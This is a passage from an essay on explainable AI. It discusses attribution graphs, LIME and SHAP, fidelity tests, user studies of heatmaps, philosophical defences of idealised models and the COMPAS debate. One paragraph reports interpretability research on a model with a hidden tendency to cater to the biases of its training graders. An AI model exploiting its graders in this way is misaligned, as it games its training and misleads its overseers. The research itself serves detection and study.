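However, a simple circuit in the sparse model doesn't explain the original, which may do the same job in a more complicated way. Developers would have to use the sparse model instead of the original, much as Motional's researchers gave their car a modified planner. The method also doesn't constrain the MLPs, where a model may still do complicated processing. And even a hundredth of a very large model's connections can be too many for a person to follow.

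### Whether people can predict a model from its graph

Ameisen and colleagues evaluate their graphs by checking whether people can interpret the features, whether the graph accounts for enough of the output, and whether the original model uses the same mechanisms. These evaluations bear on premises 1 and 2. They don't directly test premise 4, that stepping through the description lets a person foresee new cases, because none of them measures whether someone who has studied a graph can predict what the model will do next.

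The closest evidence is that the researchers themselves planned interventions that worked. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model with a hidden tendency to cater to the biases of the automated graders used in training. One such bias favoured poems followed by an extra rhyme about the poem itself. The researchers used the graphs to identify features connected with these biases, and suppressing those features cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. Knowing a system's parts should help most with this kind of task, where people have to work out what to change to get a different output. But the researchers were experts using their own tools on examples they had selected, and the study had no comparison group working without a graph.

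Other people may find the graphs much harder to use. Lindsey and colleagues say that the raw graphs are "not particularly useful" without an interactive display, and that the display takes time to master. Even the experts misread some features. In the addition problems, where they could check a feature against every pair of numbers up to 99, they found that a feature they had read as "the answer ends in 5" was really for "6 plus 9". Both kinds of feature respond to many of the same sums, but only one for answers ending in 5 should respond to 2 plus 3. Ameisen and colleagues expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as the subtle differences between kinds of refusal.

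A proper test would give one group an attribution graph and another group the same named features without the arrows, then ask both to predict the model's answers to new prompts and say what would change those answers. Any difference between the groups would come from the structure. Asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas would be useless, since anyone who knows the answer can predict "Austin" without a graph. Better questions would include prompts the model gets wrong and interventions such as replacing its Texas features with California ones, where people can't tell from general knowledge whether the model will answer "Sacramento" or still use its shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

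## Whether more accurate explanations give more understanding

Researchers judge attribution graphs mainly by how well the graphs match the language model, and most explainable AI researchers judge feature attributions the same way. Researchers usually assume that people will understand a system better if its explanation matches it more closely, but few experiments have tested this.

### Fitting a simple model to a complicated one

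One of the best-known accuracy-focused methods is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It explains one output at a time with a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate the black box. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, for example by deleting random words from a text, and records the black box's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, and the weights are the explanation.

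Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, and π gives each altered copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. L measures the mismatch between f and the surrogate g. For each copy, LIME squares the difference between their outputs and multiplies it by the copy's weight, then adds up the results. Ω measures the surrogate's complexity. Without Ω, the formula would favor an exact replica of the black box, which would have no mismatch but would be useless to people. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues limit the number of words in the explanation, so the only fact about the reader in the formula is how long a list they can handle.

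The invented loan network shows what such a score can leave out. Suppose the surrogate has to cover only two changes for the refused applicant, a job history of three years and a clean payment record. As before, making both changes helps no more than making one. The table compares a surrogate that gives each change a full point, one that gives each change half a point, and the weighted sum with the lowest possible mismatch.

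| Change | Importance | Network | Full point | Half point | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.39 |
| Longer job history | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.28 |
| No missed payment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Total mismatch | | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The full-point surrogate is wrong only about making both changes, where it is off by 1, so its mismatch is 0.25 × 1² = 0.25. The half-point surrogate is right about making both changes but off by 0.5 for each single change, so its mismatch is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.25. The two have equal fidelity, but an applicant who plans one change should use the full-point surrogate, and one who plans both should use the half-point surrogate. The best fit has a mismatch of only 0.11 but gets no score exactly right. If the surrogate could use only one of the two inputs, the lowest possible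 mismatch would triple to 0.33.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that used no more than ten words from any text, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found over 90% of those words on average. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a black box is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully there. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME's sampling and fitting also introduce uncertainty.

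SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), takes the difference between a model's average output and its output for one input, and divides it among that input's values. It adds the values one at a time, notes how much each one changes the output, and averages the changes over every possible order. Suppose the bank's typical customer, who scores 1.5, stands in for the average. The applicant's higher repayments lower the score by 1 in any order. Of the missed payment and the short job history, the one SHAP adds first doesn't change the score, and the one it adds second lowers it by 1. Each comes second in half the orders, so each gets −0.5, and the applicant's score is 1.5 − 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5.

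Lundberg and Lee prove that only this kind of averaging meets three conditions: the contributions add up to the actual output, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. The best fit in the table breaks the first condition, because it gives the applicant −0.39. They also show that LIME produces SHAP's values if it uses a particular set of importances. But SHAP's values for the job history and the missed payment are those of the half-point surrogate, which is wrong about each single change. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that people can use the contributions to work out what a change will do, even though the contributions add up to the output.

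### Deleting the most important inputs

For most systems, nobody knows which inputs truly matter, so researchers need another way to score an attribution. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the deletion test for images. The explanation ranks the pixels by importance, and a program removes them in that order, starting with the most important, while recording the network's confidence in its answer. If the explanation for a picture of a goldfish is right, confidence in "goldfish" should fall quickly. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the share of pixels removed, and lower is better. An insertion test instead adds pixels to a blank or blurred image, and a quick rise in confidence gives a better score.

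Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately leave people out of scoring explanations. A network might recognise a car partly by the road under it. People who judged the explanation against their own idea of a car would mark it down for highlighting the road, even though the road was a real cause of the answer. This is a good reason not to ask people whether an explanation looks right, but it doesn't justify skipping tests of whether they learn anything from it.

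The scores also depend on how the program removes pixels. A network can classify an oval patch of picture on a plain background as a balloon, so Petsiuk and colleagues add pixels to a blurred image in the insertion test, but replace pixels with a constant colour in the deletion test. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that deletion favours sharp heatmaps while insertion favours more spread-out ones, which helps explain why different methods score best on the two tests. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) describe the underlying difficulty as a lack of ground truth, meaning that researchers typically have no definitive standard to check an explanation against.

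### Explanations with known errors

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this difficulty by inventing both the system and its explanations. They showed 200 people wavy lines and asked them to predict whether a fictional AI would put each line in class A or class B. The researchers made each line from random ups and downs, then added a peak for class A or a valley for class B over a stretch of 15% of the line. The random part had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added one was hard to spot, and general knowledge didn't help.

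A heatmap coloured the stretch that decided the class. It showed people where to look, but they still had to work out the rule. Some participants always saw the heatmap in the right place. For the others, the researchers slid it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch. Everyone saw heatmaps while making 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

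| Heatmap correctness | People | Average correct predictions | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give a score of 50%. People whose heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct scored significantly lower than people whose heatmaps were fully correct, and people with 70% correct heatmaps also scored significantly lower than those with 85% correct ones. Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of ten percentage points or more in scores between the 70% and 55% groups. The comparison between the 100% and 85% groups was inconclusive, because the data were consistent with anything from a drop of about 15 points to a gain of about two.

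Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which making an explanation worse does no further harm. But people at 70% were already close to guessing, so they could hardly do worse. The study tested only four levels of correctness, so a steady decline that stops when people start guessing would look much the same. Either way, small differences in correctness near 100% might not matter to users, though the study was too small to settle this.

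Among the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others did little better than chance. Nobody with the 70% or 55% correct heatmaps got more than 15 right. So errors in the heatmap mostly reduced the number of people who did well, instead of lowering everyone's score a little. The errors may have kept people from discovering the rule, since someone who already knew to look for a peak or a valley could probably still have made out most of it under a 70% correct heatmap. During the practice predictions, only the group with fully correct heatmaps rose clearly above chance.

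Even with a perfect heatmap, only 14 of the 51 people could name the rule, and 12 of those 14 were among the 23 good predictors. Of the other 11 good predictors, nine described a wrong pattern and two described none. They may have used a false rule, like the broker who forecasts loans, or they may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them. One question at the end of a study can't show which. In the 85% group, 17 people named the rule, but only eight of them predicted well.

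People's impressions of their own understanding were also unreliable. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with fully correct heatmaps. More accurate participants rated their understanding higher only in the fully correct group, and even there the correlation was modest.

Every group saw some kind of heatmap, so the study can't show whether the bad ones were useless or harmful. It also tested only one kind of error and one simple rule. But it isolates fidelity better than any of the earlier experiments, and it shows how much a perfectly correct attribution can leave out. A two-step structured model of the system would have supplied the missing part in one sentence: the system finds the added feature, then answers A for a peak and B for a valley. Baer and colleagues didn't test such a description, so nobody knows how many more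 people would have predicted well with it.

### Where to look and what to look for

An earlier experiment with real image classifiers found no clear link between fidelity scores and how well people predicted the classifiers' answers. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six attribution methods on three tasks, with about 240 people in each task after screening. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated the whole procedure twice.

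In the first task, a flawed classifier told huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. By the last round, people who had studied heatmaps from the most useful method predicted 84% of its answers, compared with 63% for people who had seen no explanation. In the second task, which involved leaves from two plant families, three of the methods gave a significant but smaller benefit. In the third task, a classifier had to tell kit foxes from red foxes and got half the images shown wrong, and none of the methods helped people predict its answers.

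Colin and colleagues then scored every method with the deletion test. The scores were only weakly related to how much the methods helped people, and the relationship may have been negative. In the two tasks where heatmaps were useful, some of the least useful methods scored among the best. Low fidelity doesn't explain why heatmaps didn't help in the fox task, because the methods scored about the same there as in the other tasks.

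Colin and colleagues' result does not show that fidelity makes no difference. Baer and colleagues point out that the methods' heatmaps also differed in appearance and complexity, and that their fidelity scores often differed only slightly. The deletion test may also be a poor measure of fidelity. The result is therefore mainly evidence against using such scores to choose explanations for people. Baer and colleagues controlled how correct their heatmaps actually were, and found that correctness did have an effect.

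Colin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed in the fox task because they show which part of an image a classifier used but not which feature of that part. If a heatmap highlights an animal's ear, the classifier might be using how pointed the ear is or how wide its base is. This matters little when the highlighted regions of the two classes look very different, like snow and grass, but a lot when both are fox ears. The researchers found that heatmaps helped less the more similar these regions looked, and that this similarity predicted the failures much better than the fidelity scores did.

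### The truth and the whole truth

A heatmap can correctly show which parts of an input matter to a system and still omit most of what the system does. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) divide fidelity into soundness and completeness. Soundness is how much of an explanation is true of the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers. If a system consists of a hundred decision trees, describing them as one tree makes an explanation less sound, while correctly describing only ten of them makes it less complete.

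The system recommended music in two stages. It first found the 15 people out of 200,000 whose listening was most like the user's and took 20 artists from them. Then 100 decision trees voted on which of those artists' songs the user would like, using details such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to the recommended songs, read explanations on paper and said why they thought the system had chosen each song.

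The most sound explanations showed a sample of the actual decision trees. Less sound ones replaced all the trees with a single tree trained to imitate them, or with a tree that used just one detail of the song. The most complete explanations listed all 15 similar listeners, gave the system's confidence in each song and included a flow chart of the whole process. The least complete listed five listeners and left out the confidence and the flow chart. Four or five people saw each of four combinations: high soundness and completeness, medium soundness and completeness, sound but incomplete, and complete but unsound.

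Kulesza and colleagues scored each person's mental model from 0 to 10 by subtracting their incorrect statements from their correct ones. Three of the four best scores came from people whose explanations were both highly accurate and highly complete, while most of those with medium explanations were near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium explanations to strike the best balance and the fullest ones to overload people. On average, people with highly complete explanations named 5.5 details that the system really used and 4.6 that it didn't, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 for the others.

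Soundness was less helpful by itself. People who saw sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst mental models. People in the two groups that saw the real decision trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more information 7.0 times on average, compared with 3.3 for the others. They also looked at the flow chart less, apparently because the trees took up their attention. But the three people who trusted their explanations least had all seen the very unsound one-detail tree, and one of them couldn't understand why loudness kept appearing in it.

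Each group had only four or five people, so one talkative participant could change these results, and Kulesza and colleagues present the study as qualitative. They scored what people said about the system and didn't ask them to predict its choices. The more complete explanations also included different kinds of information, so the benefit could have come from the flow chart and not from the greater quantity. The flow chart was the part closest to a structured internal model, and it helped most. Few people mentioned it, but half of those who did went on to describe the process correctly, a higher share than for any other explanation. The confidence figures seem to have added nothing, since only two people mentioned them.

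A larger study by some of the same researchers gives more support to teaching people how the parts of a system work. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) gave 62 people a tutorial on using a personalised internet radio station. Half of them also had a 15-minute lesson on how it worked, including how it decides that two artists are similar. Everyone then answered questions about which of four actions would best bring the station closer to a given goal. Those who had the extra lesson scored significantly better, both that day and after five days of using the station at home. They had also spent more time with an instructor, which may account for some of the difference.

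### The case for fidelity

Fidelity still matters despite these results. The best argument for it is that a misleading explanation can leave people worse off than no explanation. They may act on it, like the broker's client who stays in a job to please the bank, whereas without it they would at least know they were guessing.

The experimental evidence for this is less decisive than the argument. Colin and colleagues gave one group heatmaps that marked whatever was visually striking in the image, without using the classifier. Compared with people who saw no heatmaps, this group did about 5% worse in the husky task and 6% worse in the fox task, but 2% better with the leaves. Colin and colleagues take this as a sign that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the differences are small and one is in the opposite direction. Baer and colleagues cite stronger effects from studies in which people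 worked alongside an AI. Deliberately wrong explanations made people worse at identifying birds, and in a task about architectural styles, people also did worse later without the AI's help. Those studies measured how well people did the task, though, not how well they understood the AI.

Fidelity also matters for debugging, because a developer has to find the real cause of a fault to fix it. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. On web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%. Online workers with no training in machine learning then used the explanations to mark words that the classifier should ignore. After about 11 minutes of work over three rounds, the retrained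 classifiers did much better on the web pages. An explanation that named more sensible words, such as "church" and "God", would have seemed more convincing but left the fault in place.

The wolf and husky problem comes from the same paper, in which Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs where every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. They showed 10 of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 12 students suggested that the classifier might be using the snow, and 10 trusted it. Afterwards, 25 mentioned the snow and only 3 trusted the classifier. The same students answered both times, so some may have noticed the snow just by looking again, but the change is large.

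Using snow to identify wolves was easy to recognise as a mistake because everybody knows what a wolf is. People in Baer and colleagues' task had no such knowledge, and most never worked out what a correct heatmap meant. Faithful explanations may therefore be most valuable to people who can already interpret what they point to. Schuster and Boge similarly argue that developers fixing a model and researchers looking for signs of a disease need more faithful explanations, while someone deciding whether to trust a single prediction will generally prefer one that is easier to grasp.

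### Testing in place of explaining

The philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine, how well a system performs in tests can matter more than whether anyone can explain it. His argument concerns the accuracy of the system's predictions, not of its explanations. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out the argument before replying to it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods, but evidence that they worked justified both treatments.

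London adds that convincing explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because their theory of the disease implied this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong. If a hospital chose a less accurate diagnostic system because it was easier to explain, some patients would go undiagnosed. London calls a general preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is good evidence of a benefit that makes up for the missed diagnoses. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that the public seems to partly agree. In a study using citizens' juries, people were less inclined to put explanations ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other areas.

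Hatherley and colleagues reply that accurate predictions don't help patients unless doctors use them well. People often reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results, particularly if they are experts or find the algorithm opaque. A less accurate system that doctors understand might therefore do patients more good. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that this can happen. London could accept that, since the trials London recommends would measure patients' health as well as the system's accuracy, and so would show which system was better.

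Schuster and Boge point out that there is no clear way to judge whether a system's tests are numerous and varied enough. The newsgroup classifier passed its original test easily because the test posts had the same kinds of headers as the training posts. A test on web pages exposed the problem, which supports London's view that careful testing can catch such faults. But somebody had to think of that test, and the result alone wouldn't have shown which words to remove.

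London's argument also concerns whether people need to understand a system, and leaves open what would help them do so. The answer probably depends on what those people have to decide. A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own in medicine, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation. When a doctor makes the final decision, they can check the system's output against the patient in front of them. To do that well, they need some idea of which patients the system is likely to get wrong, and they can't get that from an overall accuracy figure.

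## Whether a simplified, partly false model can explain

Any description of a large network that is short enough for a doctor to remember will misstate some of what the network does. Critics argue that such a description doesn't explain the network's output but only gives a plausible story afterwards, like a manager who hires a friend and then points to the friend's qualifications. This rationalisation objection has two premises and a conclusion:

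1. The explanatory model works differently from the system.
2. A model that works differently from the system doesn't show why the system acted as it did.
3. The explanatory model therefore only rationalises what the system did.

The first premise is true of surrogate models. LIME's weighted sum, for example, may be nothing like how the black box calculates its outputs. The premise is also true of the replacement networks behind attribution graphs, so the objection applies to structured internal models too. The dispute is about the second premise.

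*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) reports that critics have called post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" that gives people only "ersatz" understanding. Babic and Cohen (2023) describe the algorithms that produce them as "insincere-by-design". But a network isn't hiding its real motives. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) points out that explaining a decision by reasons assumes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, which black-box models don't have. It recommends treating the explanations as causal instead. If that is right, the objection depends on whether a simplified model can correctly identify what caused an output.

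### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and people who can't tell when it is wrong can't trust it.

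Rudin adds that a surrogate can match a system's outputs while using different information. Her main example is COMPAS, a secret tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. The model depended on race as well as age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's model described a pattern in the scores but not how COMPAS produced them.

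Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions need models that people can read from the start. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS was no more accurate than three rules found by the machine-learning algorithm CORELS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error. Rudin proposes banning black boxes where an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task.

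This is a strong argument for replacing COMPAS, but a weaker one for the claim that black boxes can't be explained, because an explanation can be wrong in places without being wrong about what a person wants to know. Sullivan (2024) uses the example of the London Underground map in *SIDEs*. The map straightens tunnels that bend, but passengers can still use it to see where to change trains, though not to estimate how far apart two stations are.

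### A false law that explains

The philosopher Will Fleisher defends surrogates by comparing them to scientific models, which often contain idealisations (deliberate falsehoods that make them simpler to use). As Sullivan summarises the argument, feature attributions resemble these models because they simplify a system, pick out the factors that make a difference and focus on a particular causal pattern. In *Idealization and Explainable AI*, Fleisher adds that different idealisations suit different audiences. If scientists can explain something with a model that works differently from it, the second premise of the rationalisation objection is false.

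The standard example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its absolute temperature and R a constant. The law treats a gas as particles that take up no space and don't attract each other. Real molecules do both, and the van der Waals equation corrects for this:

P = nRT / (V − nb) − an² / V²

The constant b accounts for the space the molecules take up, and a accounts for the attraction between them. With textbook values for these constants, the two equations give the following pressures for one mole (44 grams) of carbon dioxide at 27°C.

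| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.998 bar | 0.994 bar |
| 0.5 litres | 50 bar | 40 bar |
| 0.25 litres | 100 bar | 62 bar |

At 25 litres the ideal gas law is off by less than half a per cent, so its false assumptions do no harm. At half a litre it gives a pressure a quarter too high. It also predicts that halving the volume again will double the pressure, whereas the van der Waals equation predicts a rise of just over half. The law still correctly tells someone whether squeezing the gas raises its pressure, but it isn't accurate enough for designing a tank. With further squeezing at the same temperature, the gas eventually starts to turn into liquid, and the pressure stays constant until all the gas has condensed, although the law predicts that it will keep rising.

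The ideal gas law explains the pressure of a thin gas because the molecular interactions it ignores hardly affect that pressure. Sullivan points out that physicists can check this by adding increasingly accurate terms for the interactions. At low pressure and high temperature, these terms contribute almost nothing.

Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, the model attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and they later removed the assumption. Like the gas law, the model was deliberately simplified, but its simplification changed the answer to a question that people were using it to settle.

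### Why a falsehood might help

Defenders of surrogates can draw on Elgin (2022), who argues in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* that a model's falsehoods can do more than simplify it, because some patterns show up only when a model misrepresents the details. One example is a model of water dripping from a tap. The model treats the water as a vertical line and ignores gravity as the drop is about to break off, which shows why drops of different liquids have the same shape at that point. An exact calculation for one tap would have to include gravity, the shape of the nozzle and much else. Elgin argues that even someone who could do this calculation wouldn't learn from it that gravity is irrelevant to the shape, or that the same pattern holds for other liquids.

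Philosophers disagree about whether understanding can rest on falsehoods. In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik agrees with Elgin that it can. Others hold that a person who understands something must believe an approximately true explanation of it, and that idealisations only help people reach one. Potochnik reports that both sides nonetheless consider idealisations valuable and think explanations have to meet some standard of accuracy. Potochnik also distinguishes a false assumption, such as that particles don't interact, from the model it makes possible, such as the gas law, which should be approximately true.

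For black boxes, this means a false picture of a system's inside is acceptable if it leads to roughly correct answers about the system's behaviour. Both sides could accept that test, so people can build explanations before the philosophical disagreement is settled.

Elgin's argument also works only if there is a pattern for the model to reveal. Liquids do form drops in the same way, but if a network's output depends on thousands of small, unrelated influences, a simplified model of it may show a pattern that isn't there.

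### Toy models of other models

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez compares the simplest surrogates, such as short rule lists and small decision trees, to the toy models that scientists use. Toy models are extremely simple and highly idealised. Boyle's law, for example, relates only the pressure and volume of a gas. One difference is that a scientific toy model represents something in the world, while a toy surrogate represents another model.

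Páez also argues that toy surrogates don't fit either of two standard kinds of idealisation. In one, scientists simplify a problem they can't yet solve in full and expect to restore the missing details later. Restoring all the details of a surrogate would turn it back into the black box. In the other, scientists keep only the causes that made a difference. But a system often has many equally accurate surrogates that use different features, so accuracy alone can't show that any of them captures the real causes.

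Páez argues that a toy surrogate gives people understanding if it helps them use the black-box system, change its outputs and work out what the system would do in other circumstances. He also says that the surrogate should come reasonably close to the system's performance, and that researchers should test whether people can interpret it.

One of Páez's examples is a decision tree that researchers extracted from a random forest. The forest used patients' prescriptions, diagnoses and demographics to classify their risk of type 2 diabetes as high or low. In a user study, people correctly answered more questions about high-risk groups with the tree than with a list of rules. Páez suggests that patients could also use the tree to decide how to change their habits, since it shows that lowering cholesterol and tobacco use together can significantly affect their classification.

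This last step is risky because the tree is a model of the forest, not of diabetes. Sullivan warns that a simplification suitable for explaining a model may be unsuitable for advising people how to act. A change that moves a patient into the low-risk class won't necessarily make the patient healthier. A different tree might match the forest equally well without mentioning tobacco, and a patient who saw that tree would get different advice. People's success at reading the tree doesn't show which of the two to believe.

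Some evidence suggests that explanations can be useful even if they don't reproduce a system's reasoning. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced it. In another study, such explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its input changed. The second result is more relevant here, because radiologists might make better diagnoses without understanding the system any better. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring also acknowledge studies in which explanations made people rely on a system too much or left people and AI performing worse together.

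### Knowing where a model breaks down

A physicist knows not to use the ideal gas law for highly compressed carbon dioxide. Sullivan thinks the law succeeds mainly because its users generally know enough physics to understand where it is false. A loan applicant who reads a surrogate's explanation may not realise it is a simplification, and almost certainly doesn't know where it breaks down. A false model might give an engineer genuine understanding and still mislead the applicant. This is a more serious problem for Fleisher's defence than Rudin's point that explanations must be wrong somewhere.

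Whether a surrogate's errors are predictable also affects how far people can rely on it at a given level of agreement. The gas law's errors occur mainly when the gas is dense, and people can use a pressure gauge to tell when they are getting close to that point. If a surrogate agrees with a bank's network for 90% of applicants and all its errors concern people who have recently changed jobs, the bank can warn those people. If the errors are scattered unpredictably, the bank cannot give such a warning, and Rudin's argument applies in full.

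Telling people that an explanation is approximate isn't enough. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) accepts approximate explanations in science if they are presented as approximate and rigorously tested. But a general disclaimer wouldn't have stopped the refused applicant in the loan example from adding up the attributions. The applicant needed to know specifically that the attributions couldn't be added up because each held for only one change at a time.

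Developers can find these limits more easily than the scientists who first studied gases could, because they can run a black box on as many inputs as they like and record where the surrogate goes wrong. They can also compare several surrogates and examine the cases where the surrogates disagree. Sullivan suggests using several explanation methods together, much as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds, but notes that this may confuse users. Developers could make the comparison themselves and give users a single explanation with a warning about where it fails. Even then, they would miss failures on kinds of input that nobody had thought to try.

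### What a false model has to get right

The gas law and the nitrogen model suggest when an idealisation is harmless. For the questions its users will ask, an idealised model must correctly show which changes would affect the outcome, and in which direction. It can misrepresent anything that doesn't affect those answers. Its users also need a way to tell when a question falls outside the range where it works. If they need numbers, as the tank designer does, the model must also get the size of the effect right.

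Méloux and colleagues formalize the first requirement. They define an explanation as a surrogate used to answer a chosen set of causal questions about a system, and measure its fidelity by how closely its answers match the system's. On this definition, a surrogate can be good for one set of questions and bad for another. The definition doesn't cover whether the user knows which questions the surrogate is good for, so researchers would have to check that separately.

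A surrogate can match most of a system's outputs and still misrepresent how the system works. Suppose a court's tool flags any defendant with three or more previous arrests. It flags 90 out of 100 defendants in the north of the city and 10 out of 100 in the south. A surrogate that flags everyone from the north and nobody from the south will match the tool's result for 180 of the 200 defendants, or 90%. But it wrongly implies that moving south would change a northern defendant's result and that previous arrests don't matter, when the tool uses only the number of previous arrests.

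Sullivan describes two tests that separate these results. One checks whether the explanation and the system give the same outputs, and the surrogate nearly passes it. The other removes everything the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the system still reaches the same decision. The surrogate fails this test because the tool can't reach its decisions without the arrests. Sullivan didn't know of any experiment that applies the second test to explanation methods, though the insertion test for heatmaps comes close.

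ProPublica's model of COMPAS was much better than this surrogate because it included age and criminal history. But if Rudin is right about COMPAS, the model was wrong in the same way, because it implied that a defendant's race directly affected the score. It could still show which groups tended to get high scores, and Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Because COMPAS's workings are secret, outsiders can't easily change one input and rerun it to check whether race directly affects the score.

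The block diagram of the phaser bank does better, even though it described the hardware falsely. It correctly implied which controls had to match and what would still work after a failure, which was what an operator needed to know. It would have been useless to someone repairing the panel's wiring.

The diagram had an unfair advantage over a surrogate because Kieras and Bovair designed the panel to behave as the diagram implied, whereas a surrogate has to fit a system that already exists. Operators could also easily find the diagram's limits by pressing a button, but a defendant can't be sentenced again with a different record to test an explanation of COMPAS.

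## What makes an explanation accessible to people without training

Unlike the operators of Kieras and Bovair's phaser panel, most people who use an AI system are never taught how it works. They form their own idea of it by watching what it does, and sometimes that is enough to predict what it will do next. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people could predict the behavior of some very complicated algorithms without any explanation.

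### Predicting a feed without an explanation

The experiment used social media feeds, where an algorithm decides which posts appear first. Popowski and colleagues argue that people can predict an algorithm accurately only if it meets three conditions:

- It is available: the concept behind it comes readily to mind.
- It is compact: people can hold it in mind as one idea.
- It is aligned: it applies the concept in the same way as the person would.

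They wrote or adapted 25 algorithms that met different combinations of these conditions. The table shows one algorithm that meets all three conditions and three others that each fail one.

| Algorithm | What it does | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality | Ranks posts by how well written they are, as scored by the language model GPT-4o | None |
| Commas | Ranks posts by the share of their punctuation marks that are commas | Available |
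| Split quality | Ranks by writing quality or by its reverse, depending on whether a post has more likes than the median | Compact |
| Noisy likes | Ranks by number of likes, then swaps some posts at random | Aligned |

Anyone can see the commas in a post, but few people would think to count them. Split quality combines two familiar concepts into one that people don't already have.

About 50 people were tested on each algorithm, 1,250 in all. Each person studied a feed of 12 political posts, six that the algorithm had ranked very high and six very low, and could add more posts. They saw each post's text, date, likes, views, replies and retweets, but were not told how the algorithm worked. Then, in a form of forward simulation, they predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, 10 times with feedback and 30 times without.

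People averaged 85% correct with the algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% with the others. Guessing would give 50%. The lowest average for any algorithm that met all three conditions was 79.6%, and the highest for any of the others was 61.6%. Meeting only one or two conditions made no detectable difference.

The complexity of the calculation didn't matter much. People predicted a feed based on GPT-4o's scores for writing quality about 80% of the time or better, even though GPT-4o is an enormous neural network. People who saw a feed based on comma counts did little better than chance, although a few lines of code can count commas.

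The theory is partly true by definition, since anyone who has the right concept and applies it as the algorithm does will predict correctly. It was less obvious that people could find it within minutes just by looking at a feed. The test made this easier by always pairing a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth, so nobody had to judge close cases. Some of the unpredictable algorithms were also quite contrived, as the researchers acknowledge.

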